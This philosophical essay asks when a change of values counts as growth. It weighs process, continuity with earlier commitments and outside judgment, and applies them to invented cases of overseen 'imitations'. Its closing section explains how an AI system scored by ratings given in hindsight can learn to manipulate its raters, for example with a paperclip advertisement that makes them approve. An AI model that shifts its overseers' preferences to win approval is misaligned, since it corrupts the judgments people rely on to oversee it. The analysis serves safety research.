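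As with endorsement, an abrupt change shapes the person who judges it. If Manny learned about the alien scientists, he might well be grateful to them, since he now loves his daughter and is appalled at the man he was. Christman could reply that this gratitude doesn't count because the implanted values guarantee it. But Daniel's love of jazz also affects how he looks back on his weeks of listening. Applying the test therefore requires deciding which influences distort a person's view of their past and which improve it, and this is a large part of what the test was meant to settle.

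### Working towards a value one can't yet see

Daniel's inkling is puzzling because if he already valued jazz, he wouldn't have needed the weeks of listening, and if he didn't, it is unclear why he put himself through them. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, adapts a sharper version of this puzzle from Galen Strawson. If a new value follows from the values a person already has, they haven't created anything new, but if it doesn't follow, they didn't bring it about themselves. A criterion that requires self-determination would then reject every change that was really new.

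Callard's solution reverses the usual order of authority by letting the self a person is trying to become set the standard for the effort. The present self tries to understand that later self and work out how to become her. Meanwhile, the person acts on what Callard, in *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), calls proleptic reasons. Her example in an interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Agnes Callard on the Theory of Everything (Ep. 38)* (2018), is someone taking a music appreciation class. Part of the student's reason is that classical music is a great good, though she can't say much about why, and it sounds a little hollow when she tries. The rest is more embarrassing, for instance that people she admires are in the class.

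Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, doubts that working towards a new value takes a special kind of reason. He used to hate running, but he liked being outside and clearing his mind, so he kept at it until he loved the running itself. Ordinary reasons were enough at every stage, and he acquired more of them as he went. His disagreement with Callard hardly matters for judging legitimacy, since on both views a person can sensibly work towards a value that they only half understand.

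Aspiring gangsters are a harder case. Callard started her book thinking that people could aspire to anything they could value. But whenever she described someone aspiring to be a gangster, the story could equally be about ambition, in which a person pursues on a larger scale what they already want. She concluded that we only call something aspiration if we think its goal is good. This excludes the gangster, but it means that judging the process depends on judging the result. Anyone who wants to judge the process separately has to drop the condition. Then a recruit who senses something noble in an extremist movement, goes to its meetings and gradually learns to love it looks a lot like Daniel.

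### Whether reasons did the work

Kelters (2022), in *Understanding the Ethics of Changing Moral Dispositions*, focuses more on what produces a change than on who controls it. Annie and Bernard both believe that they should give a fifth of their income to charity, but neither does. Annie watches accurate news reports about the people her money would help. They tell her nothing new, but they move her, and she starts giving. Bernard gets himself to give by listening to a charismatic crowd chanting "yay charity!" The two methods work equally well, and their effects last equally long. Kelters thinks we would still prefer Annie's method, because Bernard's never brought him into contact with a reason for giving.

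Kelters calls the resulting principle a "rationalizability requirement". An influence on someone's moral dispositions should show them a real reason for the change, and they should change because they see that reason. A cosmic ray that made someone willing to help an escaped slave by altering a few neurons would fail the requirement completely. A religious song might fail in part if it describes a good life but wins people over mainly with its tune.

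A legitimate process can involve emotion, as long as the emotion connects the reason to the change. The person doesn't have to believe the reason. For example, Jerry is convinced that seatbelts never save anyone, then sees a crash in which the belted driver lives and the unbelted passenger dies. He explains it away but finds himself wearing a seatbelt from time to time, and Kelters sees nothing wrong with the influence.

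Kelters's and Ammann's criteria give different results in these cases. Bernard does well on both of Ammann's marks because he chose the chanting and could have walked off. Jerry does badly on both because he didn't choose to see the crash and couldn't have stopped it from affecting him. Kelters also treats the requirement as one consideration among several, and would be happy for empty rhetoric to save an addict if nothing else worked.

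### Pills, sudden insight and vows

If every change that bypasses a person's judgment and alters the brain directly were illegitimate, the changes antidepressants cause would be too. A commenter on Ammann's account tried this rule and then noticed the problem. Suppose a depressed woman takes antidepressants and starts to care about her friends and her work again. Sometimes the drug only lifts a mood and the values were there all along, but suppose hers had really gone. She chose the tablets and can come off them with her doctor's help, so she does well on Ammann's criteria. She passes Christman's test if it doesn't trouble her that a tablet changed her values. Kelters's requirement counts against the tablets because they present no reasons, but the benefit can outweigh this. It also seems relevant that she can now respond to reasons that meant nothing to her before, such as a friend's loneliness.

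Her consent doesn't cover everything that might result, though. As the commenter pointed out, a drug that cures most people might give somebody schizophrenia, and agreeing to take the drug doesn't mean agreeing to that outcome.

Sudden insight does badly on Ammann's second mark, because nobody can slow or redirect a change that happens in an instant. In 2015, photographs of Aylan Kurdi, a three-year-old refugee who had drowned in the Mediterranean, circulated widely. Kelters notes that few people learned much from them, since the press had already reported many such deaths, but that they shifted the European debate for a time. It would be odd to call that change illegitimate because it was quick. In *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book, Thomason reports Callard's view that moments of "let's go for it" belong to a longer journey. It is therefore sensible to apply Ammann's mark by asking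 whether the person was free to reconsider afterwards.

Other processes only work if people can't back out. Another commenter compared them to a hanging bridge on which anyone who stops halfway may get hurt. Ammann found this example somewhat persuasive but was willing to rule out some good changes to keep the criterion. By contrast, in his later book, *The Politics of Persons*, Christman doesn't require that people be able to revise their commitments, because some commitments define a person so completely that requiring this would be unrealistic.

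A reasonable position lies between these. A nun who takes final vows gives up the power to turn back, but only after living in the convent for years, when she could still leave. Elsa's situation is very different because the cult took that power away without telling her.

### Clean processes with terrible results

The commenter who raised antidepressants also imagined a pill that gives whoever takes it a million dollars and makes them 1% more like a mass murderer. Suppose a man takes fifty of these pills, one at a time, with full knowledge of what they do and without being coerced. He can stop whenever he likes, but each pill makes him less likely to want to. By the end, he has fifty million dollars and is halfway to being a mass murderer.

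Kelters's requirement rules out this change, because the money may be a reason to take the pill, but the chemistry changes him. It doesn't rule out the corruption of an honest civil servant, an example Kelters borrows from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. The civil servant avoids thinking about the benefits of corruption because he is afraid that they would corrupt him. Those benefits are real, since a few bribes might pay for his children's education. If he thought about them clearly and at length, with nobody pushing him, he might become corrupt by responding to genuine reasons. Kelters agrees that he should avoid thinking about them.

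A defender of process legitimacy could say that the process must have been flawed somewhere, perhaps because the official thought about the school fees and forgot the people who would have to pay the bribes. That may be true, but if the only sign of a flaw is that he ended up corrupt, the defender is judging the change by its result rather than by the process. Ammann's more modest view, that legitimacy doesn't settle whether the new values are good, is easier to defend. It also means that an overseer could find an imitation's change legitimate and still have good reason not to rely on it.

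### Verdicts on the three cases

Under process legitimacy, others should accept the change in Case 1 (the judge), provided that the imitation chose its own reading and could have stopped. It had rest, time and able opponents, and it already knows how its view arose and isn't troubled by that. The overseer should check that nobody slanted the reading list or picked opponents who were meant to lose. The change might still fail Kelters's requirement if none of the arguments gave a real reason to stop caring about strangers. But anyone who claims that none did is relying on their own view of how much strangers matter, which a neutral assessor of the process can't do.

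*Case 2, the clerk.* This change is illegitimate, even though many people would admire the result. Unless the imitation agreed to thirty years of checking forms and could have stopped, the change fails both of Ammann's marks, and exhaustion is not a reason to be generous. The verdict might be less harsh if the overseer found that the imitation had learned something true from its years alone, such as what it is like when nobody comes to help. Otherwise the clerk is like Manny, with better values that it did nothing to earn, and the overseer who set the work is like the alien scientists.

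In Case 3, that of the engineer, the verdict depends on what happened during that hour. The overseer would need to know who designed the virtual environment, whether the imitation entered it willingly and could leave, and what it met there. If it encountered the suffering or the complexity of living things, the experience may have been like the photographs of Aylan Kurdi, and it doesn't matter much that the imitation can't put its reasons into words. If the environment just produced awe, and would have produced the same awe for a flag or a brand of shoes, it was more like the cosmic ray. Even if the imitation did come to see the worth of all living things, that gives no obvious reason to stop caring about one's own family, and the overseer should ask what caused that part of the change.

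## Continuity with earlier commitments

An overseer may never learn what happened during an hour like the engineer's, but it will usually know what she valued before. It can then apply the continuity criterion by asking whether her earlier self could recognise her new values as an acceptable development of its commitments.

The earlier self has two advantages as a judge of the change. Its standards predate the change, so its approval can't be a by-product of it, as a convert's may be. The life it is judging is also its own. A nun who used to be a lawyer can tell her brother that her life is none of his business, but it is harder for her to say that to her earlier self.

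"Could recognise as acceptable" is vague, though, and people who appeal to continuity may mean any of these:

- *Resemblance*: the new values are much like the old ones.
- *Earlier approval*: the earlier self would have approved of the new values.
- *Correction*: the new outlook explains and corrects faults in the old one that the earlier self could have recognised as faults.

Resemblance between old and new values is the easiest kind of continuity to check and the least useful. A bookkeeper can become a thief by giving up only the belief that taking money from his employer is theft, whereas a gangster who goes straight may have to change almost all his values. Other people can take a large change as a warning that they can no longer predict someone from his past, but they can't tell from its size whether he has become better or worse.

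Asking whether the earlier self would have approved works for the bookkeeper, whose honest former self would have been appalled, and for small changes that the earlier self would have welcomed. It is less clear how to judge a change that the earlier self refused in advance.

### The nobleman's promise

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. A socialist, he means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of the man who asks as "his corrupted later self". In middle age he does ask, and she refuses.

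Parfit thinks she is right. On his view, a person stays the same person over time through a chain of psychological connections, such as memories and character traits, and these connections can be stronger or weaker. When they are weak enough, it makes sense to speak of an earlier and a later self. Only the person who received a promise can release someone from it, and the young man who received this one is no longer there.

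Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that on the same view nobody can bind another self by a promise. If the middle-aged landowner is a different self, the young man was giving away somebody else's land. Beck adds that twenty years have presumably changed the wife too, so she may no longer be the self who promised. And since marriage vows lapse when a spouse dies, she may now be the young man's widow, with no say over the document. The serious point behind the joke is that as the connection between the two men weakens, the older one has less right to release her from her promise, but the younger one also had less right to commit him.

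Beck seems right about the promise. But the wife could be free to break it and her husband could still be corrupt, so the dispute doesn't settle how to judge his change. For that, it matters why he changed. Suppose he has simply come to enjoy the income. The young man foresaw exactly this and was right to fear it. Now suppose instead that he has spent ten years watching freed peasants lose their plots to moneylenders, and wants to keep the land together as a cooperative. The young socialist might well agree if he heard the reasons, yet his promise blocks both men equally, because he made it before there were any reasons to hear. (Researchers who model AI systems that influence people's preferences call a similar danger "reward lock-in".)

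Earlier approval is therefore more plausible if it means what the earlier self would say after learning what the later one has learned.

### Dementia and advance directives

The question of how far a past self may bind a later one also comes up in hospitals. In an advance directive, a person sets out how doctors should treat them if they can no longer decide for themselves. Suppose a historian signs one refusing antibiotics if she ever has severe dementia. Years later she has it and doesn't remember the document. She spends contented days in the garden, then catches pneumonia.

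The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin and the law professor Rebecca Dresser disagree about whose outlook should count in such a case. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, explains that Dworkin distinguishes experiential interests, which concern having pleasant experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones, from critical interests, which concern what makes a person's life a good one. When someone can no longer form a view of her life as a whole, Dworkin thinks others should follow the views she used to hold, which favours the historian's directive. Dresser replies that a patient's interests depend on the capacities she has now. She calls it "nonsense" to claim that dignity or privacy affects the well-being of many patients with severe mental impairments. She also points out that people can misjudge in advance what living with dementia will be like, and the historian may not have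 foreseen the garden.

Franklin-Hall's own view lies between these. He prefers less dramatic examples because he thinks matters of life and death distort people's judgment. In one, Ms Bell always wanted her heirlooms to stay in the family. Now that she has advanced dementia, she gives them away to neighbours and takes joy in it. When her daughter reminds her of what she used to want, she makes a joke and changes the subject.

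For Franklin-Hall, what matters is whether Ms Bell is *answerable* for the change, meaning that it would make sense to ask her why she changed her mind. If she can still understand what she used to value and why, her new view revises and replaces the old one, even if she never thought about it and her interest in heirlooms just faded. If she can't, she hasn't revised her view. He quotes the philosopher Dennis McKerlie on such a patient, who "did not change her mind, the disease changed her mind". Ms Bell's wish to keep the heirlooms in the family then survives as an *enduring interest*, which her daughter has to weigh against her mother's pleasure in giving things away.

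To help with the weighing, Franklin-Hall suggests imagining Ms Bell just before the illness and asking what she would want if she saw how her later self lives, sympathised with that life, and knew she was about to take her later self's place. This test still relies on the earlier self's approval, but gives her information about her later life. It would also have helped the nobleman's wife.

A good question to put to any convert is whether they can fairly explain the merits of their old values. Franklin-Hall's discussion of people's interests suggests this question, though he doesn't offer it as a test of growth. His example of a healthy change is Don, who meant to stay a bachelor for life and is now happily married with a child. Don finds his old outlook alien, but he can still say what appealed to him about having no family duties. A recruit who can say only that he used to be asleep may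 have lost his old values without reconsidering them. A good answer is weaker evidence than a bad one, however, because a cynic can often describe the idealism he gave up extremely well.

### Gandhi and the pills

*Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (Alexander, 2012) gives a version of an older thought experiment in which somebody offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses because he is a pacifist and doesn't want anyone to die. He is then offered a million dollars to take a pill that would make him only 1% less reluctant to murder. He accepts, because with 99% of his reluctance he still wouldn't kill anyone and the money could save lives, and then he gets the same offer again.

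Suppose each pill makes Gandhi 1% more murderous. Perhaps he would be willing to take five and no more. But after five, the man deciding about the sixth is only 95% Gandhi, who cares a little less about pacifism and finds the original Gandhi somewhat self-righteous. If each Gandhi is comfortable with a successor 5% more murderous than himself, he will keep taking pills until he is killing people.

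Suppose each pill leaves 99% of the weight the commitment had before. After *n* pills, 0.99ⁿ of the original weight remains.

| Pills taken | Share of the original commitment left |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 5 | 95% |
| 50 | 61% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 200 | 13% |

At each step, the current self accepts a loss of 1%. But the first Gandhi would have refused to drop to 37% all at once, so a hundred approvals in a row, each by the immediate predecessor, don't add up to approval by the person who started. This is also a problem for the suggestion that people can safely idealize themselves in small steps, with each version approving the next.

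Each step down the slope needs a motive. A reader commenting on *Gandhi, murder pills, and mental illness* (erratio, 2010) observed that whether someone can be talked into such a pill depends on whether they have other values that can compete with the one at stake. Gandhi's competing value is charity, so one good motive can lead him to weaken another.

An overseer who compares an imitation only with the previous day's version could approve every one of those hundred steps. If the imitation runs fast enough, all hundred could happen between two inspections, and the overseer would see one abrupt change even though the imitation had changed gradually.

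### Fixed limits

Alexander's remedy is a "Schelling fence", a Schelling point that someone commits in advance to defend. A Schelling point, as he uses the term, is an arbitrary point that takes on special value as a dividing line. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills, which would leave him with five million dollars and 95% of his pacifism. If he doesn't trust his oath, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth.

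Refusing the first pill would be safer still, but it would mean turning down a million dollars to avoid a change that hardly anyone would notice. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Reacting to the Possibility of Slippage* describes the same problem in politics, where people may oppose a measure they support in principle because they fear what it will lead to. They can support the measure if everyone believes that a limit will hold.

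For this to work, Gandhi has to measure the loss from where he started, since no single pill takes more than 1%. He also has to put the limit beyond his own later control, because 95%-Gandhi will want to set a new one at 90%. He needs the friend for this, as the nobleman needed his wife.

But a fence stops improvement as effectively as it stops corruption. If a slave owner's commitment to owning people lost 1% of its weight each time he talked to an abolitionist, a fence at 95% would end the conversations after the fifth. His original self would have refused the drop to 37% as firmly as Gandhi would.

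A fixed limit is therefore better as a trigger for review than as a ban. When an imitation's commitment falls to 95%, the overseer could pause it and investigate why, perhaps by restarting an earlier copy and asking for its opinion. The overseer would still need a way to tell the slave owner's change from Gandhi's, because neither resemblance to the earlier self nor a simple yes or no from it is enough to distinguish them.

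### Changes that correct a fault

In *Explanation and Practical Reason* (Taylor 1989), the philosopher Charles Taylor argues against the common assumption that settling a moral disagreement requires a criterion that both sides accept and that is sufficient to decide between them. Deep disagreements often have no such criterion. But it may still be possible to show that moving from one view to the other is a gain and that moving back would be a loss. He describes three ways to show this.

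The new view may explain why the old one ran into trouble. Physicists in the Aristotelian tradition held that nothing moves unless something is moving it, so they looked in vain for whatever kept pushing a cannonball after it left the cannon. On theories like Galileo's, continued motion needs no push. This explains why the cannonball keeps flying and why the search failed, while the older physics had no similar explanation of Galileo's theory.

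The new view may instead succeed in a way that holders of the old one can neither explain nor dismiss. Followers of Plato and Aristotle thought science should reveal humanity's proper place in the cosmos, and they expected little from people who merely tinkered with nature. They could have dismissed a few useful recipes, but Taylor thinks they could not dismiss the enormous practical success of modern science, because everyone already knows that being able to get things done is one kind of understanding.

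Or the person may have taken a step that by its nature reduces error, such as clearing up a confusion. In Taylor's example, Joe isn't sure whether he loves Anne, because he also resents her and has vaguely assumed that people can't do both. When he sees that they can, he realises that he does love her. He trusts his new view because he knows he reached it by clearing up that confusion.

Alasdair MacIntyre, whose work Taylor draws on, describes what this is like for someone whose whole way of understanding things has broken down. His essay *Epistemological crises, dramatic narrative, and the philosophy of science* (MacIntyre, 2006; first published in 1977) gives the example of a man who believes his colleagues value him highly until his employer suddenly fires him. Everything he took as evidence of their respect now looks open to other readings. In a passage that Corfield (2006) quotes in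 *More about MacIntyre*, MacIntyre says that such a crisis ends when the person finds a new story that explains both how they could intelligibly have held their old beliefs and how those beliefs could have misled them so badly, neither of which a convert explains by saying only "I was wicked."

Correction is a version of continuity, but it allows for conversion, so the new values needn't look much like the old ones. *MacIntyre, Narrative Rationality and Faith* (Early, 2001) lists three requirements that MacIntyre sets for a tradition of thought to survive a crisis: its followers must solve the problem, explain why they couldn't solve it before, and keep some basic continuity with what they used to believe. A solution from a rival tradition meets only the first two, but Early argues that converting to the rival can still be rational.

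Taylor's example of moral growth is Pete, who used to scream at his parents, boss his younger siblings around and feel constantly cheated. Without quite noticing, he had assumed that his family owed him more because he was the eldest. Once he recognised the assumption, he couldn't defend it, and he now thinks nobody should treat their family as he did. Even the old Pete would never have accepted the principle he was acting on. No one could plausibly describe the reverse change as clearing up a confusion.

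Karl, an invented example of a change that fails, believes it is wrong to kill innocent people. He joins a movement and comes to support killing members of a minority. Taylor notes that people who defended Nazi murders pleaded exceptions to the ban on killing instead of attacking it directly. They claimed that the victims weren't really human, were dangerous, or had committed terrible crimes. Karl does the same, and still claims to believe that killing the innocent is wrong. His new outlook doesn't correct any fault in that belief, and it depends on false claims about the victims that his old self could have checked. If he left the movement after getting to know some members of the minority, that change would be a correction.

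The weakness of this test is that stories are easy to invent. A movement can tell every unhappy recruit that he was miserable because society lied to him, which appears to explain both his old beliefs and why they failed. An overseer should therefore look for evidence from before the change that the fault was real. While Pete was still screaming at his parents, they had told a social worker that he felt cheated. A recruit's diary, by contrast, might show no sign of the emptiness he now says he always felt.

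The overseer could also ask the changed person what would persuade them that their new view is also wrong. MacIntyre contrasts Hamlet, for whom the standards of truth remain in question, with Jane Austen's Emma. Emma gives up her mistaken view of her friend Harriet's social position, adopts Mr Knightley's, and never has cause to doubt it. MacIntyre thinks people can claim at most to have the best account so far. A convert who thinks he has reached the final truth may still have improved, but he is less likely to notice his next mistake.

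A change that passes this test is an improvement only relative to the old outlook. Taylor says explicitly that his arguments show one view to be less wrong than another, and leave open whether a third is better than both. Someone who stops wanting to kill his neighbours but still despises them has made progress, but it would be unwise to trust him to treat them well.

### Whether continuity protects a bad starting point

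The main objection to requiring continuity is that it gives authority to whatever a person happened to value first. If those values were cruel, holding the person to them preserves the cruelty and rules out the deepest kind of moral reform. Requiring new values to resemble the old ones, or to stay within fixed limits, doesn't avoid this problem. Requiring the earlier self's approval does little better, since few slave traders would have agreed in advance to become abolitionists.

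Taylor acknowledges that arguing from what someone already accepts can look like "a formula for conservatism", and says that John Stuart Mill made a similar complaint about moral views based on intuition. He replies that people accept more than they have put into words, and that most of them defend bad practices by making exceptions. Someone who opposed votes for women in the nineteenth century might have granted that women were human beings with a claim to equal treatment, but added that *unfortunately* they were too weak for public life. Argument and experience can undermine a claim like that, giving the person a reason to change based on something they had already granted.

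Taylor's example of a larger reform is punishment. In the mid-eighteenth century, crowds in France watched a man die by public torture for parricide. Taylor argues that they had always accepted the ordinary reason not to cause pain, but they also believed that such a crime had upset a meaningful order in the universe and that only a gruesome punishment could restore it. Without that belief, much less weighs against the reason not to cause pain. Taylor admits that other causes also contributed to the change. On this account, correction allows for very deep reform, provided that the old outlook contained the materials for it.

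A man who has never cared about other people's suffering, and makes no excuses for it, may be unable to recognise any fault in himself. If he woke up kind one morning, we could not call the change growth on the grounds that it corrected a fault he could already recognise, though nearly everyone around him would call it growth. Taylor accepts that reason cannot settle a disagreement between people who share no starting point, and that some disagreements between very different cultures may be of this kind.

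Another danger is reading too much into the old outlook. Taylor suggests that people everywhere have some sense that human beings are especially important, and apologises for how vague this is. When commitments are that vague, almost any change can look like a development of them. The young nobleman's concern for the peasants could lead him to set up a cooperative or to plan to shoot the landlords, and he could describe either as what he had wanted all along.

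The objection therefore applies to correction only when the person's values were all bad. Most people, including most slave traders, probably hold some better values alongside their worst ones.

### Verdicts on the three cases

Case 1, the judge, looks like corruption, because the judge would have been horrified to learn what the imitation now believes. To pass, the imitation would have to explain why the suffering of strangers seemed to matter and identify a mistake in this that the judge could recognise. It might point to a real inconsistency, such as the judge giving to some famines and ignoring others, but that is a reason to give more evenly and doesn't show that none of the victims matter. The opposite change, from indifference to concern, is easy to describe as noticing something one had ignored. The overseer could put the imitation's arguments to the judge's saved state, and should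 change the verdict if the judge then agrees that the old view was mistaken.

In Case 2, the overseer needs to know more about the clerk's old excuses. If he used to tell himself that he would give once he had saved a bit more, but always found he needed more still, the imitation may have seen through an excuse that he half knew was one. Its new generosity would then be growth, even though its values no longer resemble his. If he was untroubled by his meanness and the imitation can't say what was wrong with it, one outlook has simply replaced another over the thirty years. Giving away *nearly everything* also needs more explanation than no longer being mean.

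*Case 3, the engineer.* This change fails as things stand, because the imitation can't say what was wrong with caring about its profession and family. The engineer might have welcomed reverence for living things as an addition to what she already loved, so the break in continuity lies mainly in what the imitation has lost. The overseer should ask it what used to be good about its work and family. If it can answer with some understanding, then on Franklin-Hall's account it has changed its mind, and it may still find the reasons. If the question no longer means anything to it, the old attachments may survive as enduring interests, and the overseer shouldn't let the imitation cut off the family because of that one hour.

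## Later judgment by outsiders

Under the outside judgment criterion, other people decide whether a change was growth, because they did not go through it and can see what came of it. The engineer's family, for example, would have their own opinion of that hour.

Suppose a heavy drinker joins a strict church, gives up alcohol and says he has become a gentler father. He probably believes it. But his wife and children didn't convert, so the conversion can't have changed what they mean by "gentle", and they know whether he shouts less and whether the children still go quiet when he comes into the room.

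The best argument for trusting outsiders is that they can see the effects of a change and judge them by standards the change hasn't altered. The drinker's family can do this, whereas he judges the effects by his new standards, and his earlier self, whose standards were still unaltered, never saw them. His family also have to live with him, and if growth partly means treating other people better, it would be odd to leave out their judgment.

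But real outsiders have biases. His wife may resent the church for taking up every Sunday, and his old friends may just miss him at the pub. Moral philosophers have tried to describe an outsider without these biases.

### The impartial spectator and the ideal observer

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith thought that we judge other people by imagining ourselves in their situation and noticing whether we can share their feelings. To judge ourselves, we imagine how our conduct would look to an "impartial spectator", a fair and well-informed person with nothing to gain or lose from it.

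Smith's best-known example is a humane European who hears that an earthquake has swallowed China. The man says some sad things about it and sleeps soundly, although he would lie awake all night if he were to lose his little finger in the morning. Yet he would be horrified at the idea of letting a hundred million strangers die to save the finger. His explanation is that the man's feelings for strangers are weak, but the man can see himself as a spectator would, as one person among many.

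Roderick Firth gave a more formal account in 1952, in which an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts and can imagine them vividly. It has no special interest in or feelings about anyone involved, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. Firth leaves moral facts out of its knowledge because including them would make the definition circular.

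An ideal observer, unlike the idealized self that Sobel and Carlsmith discuss, doesn't start from the changed person's own desires, so a convert's new values can't affect its verdict. But nobody can consult an ideal observer, and Richard Brandt objected that two observers who met all of Firth's conditions might still disagree. Smith's spectator is easier to consult but exists only in the imagination, and a convert can easily imagine one who shares the new faith.

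An overseer would therefore need actual people as judges, and could use both accounts to guide the choice. The judges should know the facts, try hard to imagine the position of everyone affected, and have no stake in the answer.

### Judging conversions by conduct

Ministers in eighteenth-century New England faced this problem in practice. Religious revivals were producing large numbers of sudden converts, all of them sure that God had changed them, and some were plainly mistaken. In 1746 the Massachusetts minister Jonathan Edwards published *Religious Affections*, which lists twelve signs of a true conversion. Several concern the convert's inner life, such as humility and a love of divine things for their own sake, but the twelfth is conduct, which Edwards calls the chief sign of all (Part 3).

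Edwards requires the conduct to cover the whole of a person's life. A true convert must be forgiving and charitable as well as avoid theft and drunkenness, and must give up the sins they are fondest of. They must also make religion the main business of their life and persevere in it until they die, despite "trials", by which he means anything that makes it hard to go on, such as contempt or the loss of property.

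Edwards says false converts bargain like Pharaoh, who offered to let the Israelites go if they stayed nearby, then if they left their children behind, and then if they left their cattle. Fear can also make someone behave well, but only until the fear fades. And a vice may only change its form. A man who gives up debauchery may become so proud of his conversion that he ends up worse than before.

Edwards made only modest claims about how well this works on other people. *Showing What Are Distinguishing Signs of Truly Gracious and Holy Affections*, which opens the same part of the treatise, denies that any signs could let Christians tell with certainty which of their neighbours have gracious affections. They can judge only as far as their own safety requires. The differences may be too small to see early on, as with newly hatched doves and vultures. Neighbours also can't see a person's heart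 or what the person does in secret. Edwards thought a person's conduct might be infallible evidence if neighbours could see as much of it as the person's own conscience does.

An overseer could record nearly everything an imitation does, and so know it almost as a person knows their own conduct, better than any neighbour could. But Edwards also held that the proper test is what people cling to when they are free to follow their own inclinations, and an imitation that knows it is being recorded may not feel free.

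In *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902), the psychologist William James turned Edwards's view into a general rule: "By their fruits ye shall know them, not by their roots." He was arguing against "medical materialism", his name for dismissing a religious experience by finding a bodily cause for it, such as attributing Saint Paul's vision to a brain lesion. James replied that scientific theories also depend on the state of the scientist's body, yet nobody tests them by examining it. Saint Teresa gave a similar answer to critics who said her visions came from the devil. She said that everyone who knew her, including her confessor, could see she had become a better person, and that the devil was unlikely to have removed her vices.

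Judging a change by its results conflicts directly with process legitimacy. James seems right that a strange or unhealthy cause doesn't make a value bad. But results take time to appear, and until they do, the cause may be the best guide to what they will be. James himself thought the origins of religious states were worth studying, partly to learn how those states might go wrong.

A more serious difficulty is that a fanatic can pass Edwards's test. A committed terrorist may let the cause govern every part of his life, work at it tirelessly and stick to it through prison and torture. Edwards could rule out the terrorist because he judged conduct by Christian rules, which he took to be correct. Without such a standard, lasting conduct shows that a change is deep and sincere, but not that it is good. James proposed judging by common sense and ordinary human standards, and admitted that their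 verdicts would hold only "on the whole".

### Why hindsight is tempting

If a change should be judged by its results, it seems natural to wait as long as possible before judging it. Bernard Williams gave the best-known argument for this in his essay *Moral Luck*. He imagined a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who leaves his family to live on a tropical island where he hopes to become a great artist. The painter can't know beforehand whether he has the talent. Williams thought that success may justify the choice in retrospect, but that nothing will justify it if the painter fails because he lacks the talent. Even if he succeeds, he might have no justification he could offer the family he left.

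This is partly right, since most people do think differently of the painter once they have seen the paintings. But being glad about how a choice turned out is different from having been right to make it. In *“I'll Be Glad I Did It” Reasoning* (2009), the philosopher Elizabeth Harman describes a fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking of having a baby. The girl knows that if she has one, she will love the child and be glad she did. Harman thinks that this later gladness would be entirely reasonable, but that the girl should still wait.

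Harman's target is a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. According to this principle, a person should prefer something now if two conditions hold:

- She reasonably believes that she will reasonably prefer it later.
- She reasonably believes that she won't then be in a worse position to know the facts or judge what is valuable.

A similar principle for beliefs is plausible because beliefs always aim at the truth, and the truth about a given matter stays the same. But preferences can reasonably depend on whom we love, and the mother has a particular child to love, while the girl doesn't yet.

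Asking which choice would leave someone gladder doesn't help. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and can barely cope. A fifth would make the whole family worse off. Mary would be passionately glad that the child existed if she had one, but only mildly glad to have been sensible if she didn't.

In one of Harman's cases, someone who is a bit lazy and likes to challenge authority considers joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. They know the army would make them tough and respectful, and that they would come to value these traits. Harman argues that this is no reason to join, although many people would find it persuasive.

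In ordinary cases, expecting to be glad of a choice is still good evidence that the choice is better. Harman decides to work on a paper instead of going to the cinema because she will be glad of it tomorrow. Her reasoning is sound because the reason she will be glad is that working was better. Expected gladness is not good evidence if it would be unreasonable, if it would come from misleading information or attachment to someone, or if the person could no longer identify with who they would otherwise have been, as is often true of converts.

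Parents' advice about having children may be unreliable, like the advice of Paul's vampires. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, argues that a woman can decide rationally whether to become a mother by relying on what others tell her about the value of motherhood. She also discusses the objection that parents' testimony is distorted by how glad they are that their children exist. Asking grandparents instead wouldn't help much, because they are usually glad the children exist too.

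The philosopher R. Jay Wallace (2016), in *Précis of The View from Here*, explains how this attachment can extend to past wrongs. To affirm something, in his sense, is to prefer that it not have been otherwise. A woman who affirms her child's existence is committed to affirming whatever was necessary for it, including a decision to conceive that was wrong when she made it. Wallace denies that this justifies the decision afterwards, and says the same of Williams's painter.

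The commitment extends beyond a person's own decisions. Many people love expensive activities, and Wallace argues that this commits them to affirming the unjust social conditions that made those activities possible. He adds that our attachments may commit us to affirming atrocities without which the people we love would never have been born.

This problem also affects outsiders' judgment. Suppose a religious movement drives its neighbours off their land and founds a town there. Two centuries later, the townspeople seem like ideal judges because they did not undergo the founders' conversion and know all its effects, yet they cannot wish that the founders had stayed at home. They love their homes and their children, none of which would then exist. They may still be able to say that the founders did wrong, as Wallace's view allows. Their inability to wish the founding away is no evidence that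 the founders did right.

### Judging before the change can affect the judges

Hindsight is even more dangerous when someone chooses actions in order to get good verdicts. AI safety researchers encountered this problem while debating eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows, such as whether someone has tampered with a camera. In one kind of scheme, the system predicts the outcome of each possible action, people rate those outcomes, and the system learns which action to choose from the ratings.

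The verdict depends on whether people rate the outcome before or after the system changes them. Suppose the system could show people an advertisement that makes them obsessed with paperclips. If people judge the predicted outcome before seeing the advertisement, they reject a world of happy paperclip enthusiasts. If they are asked after seeing it, they are enthusiasts themselves and strongly approve.

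Suppose people today would rate the advertisement 1 out of 10 and an honest documentary 7. Afterwards, those who saw the advertisement would rate it 10, and those who saw the documentary would still rate it 7. Training on today's ratings favours the documentary, but training on later ratings favours the advertisement. This can happen without anyone intending to manipulate, because scoring actions in hindsight rewards whatever makes the later judges approve.

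Judging in foresight avoids the problem because people reach their verdict before the action can change them. But they have to understand a future they have never lived in, which may contain new technologies, social norms and ideologies. They may not be able to tell whether its inhabitants are happy because life is good or because somebody manipulated them. They may then rely on how happy those people seem, or on the reports those people write, which would bring back the problem of judging in hindsight.

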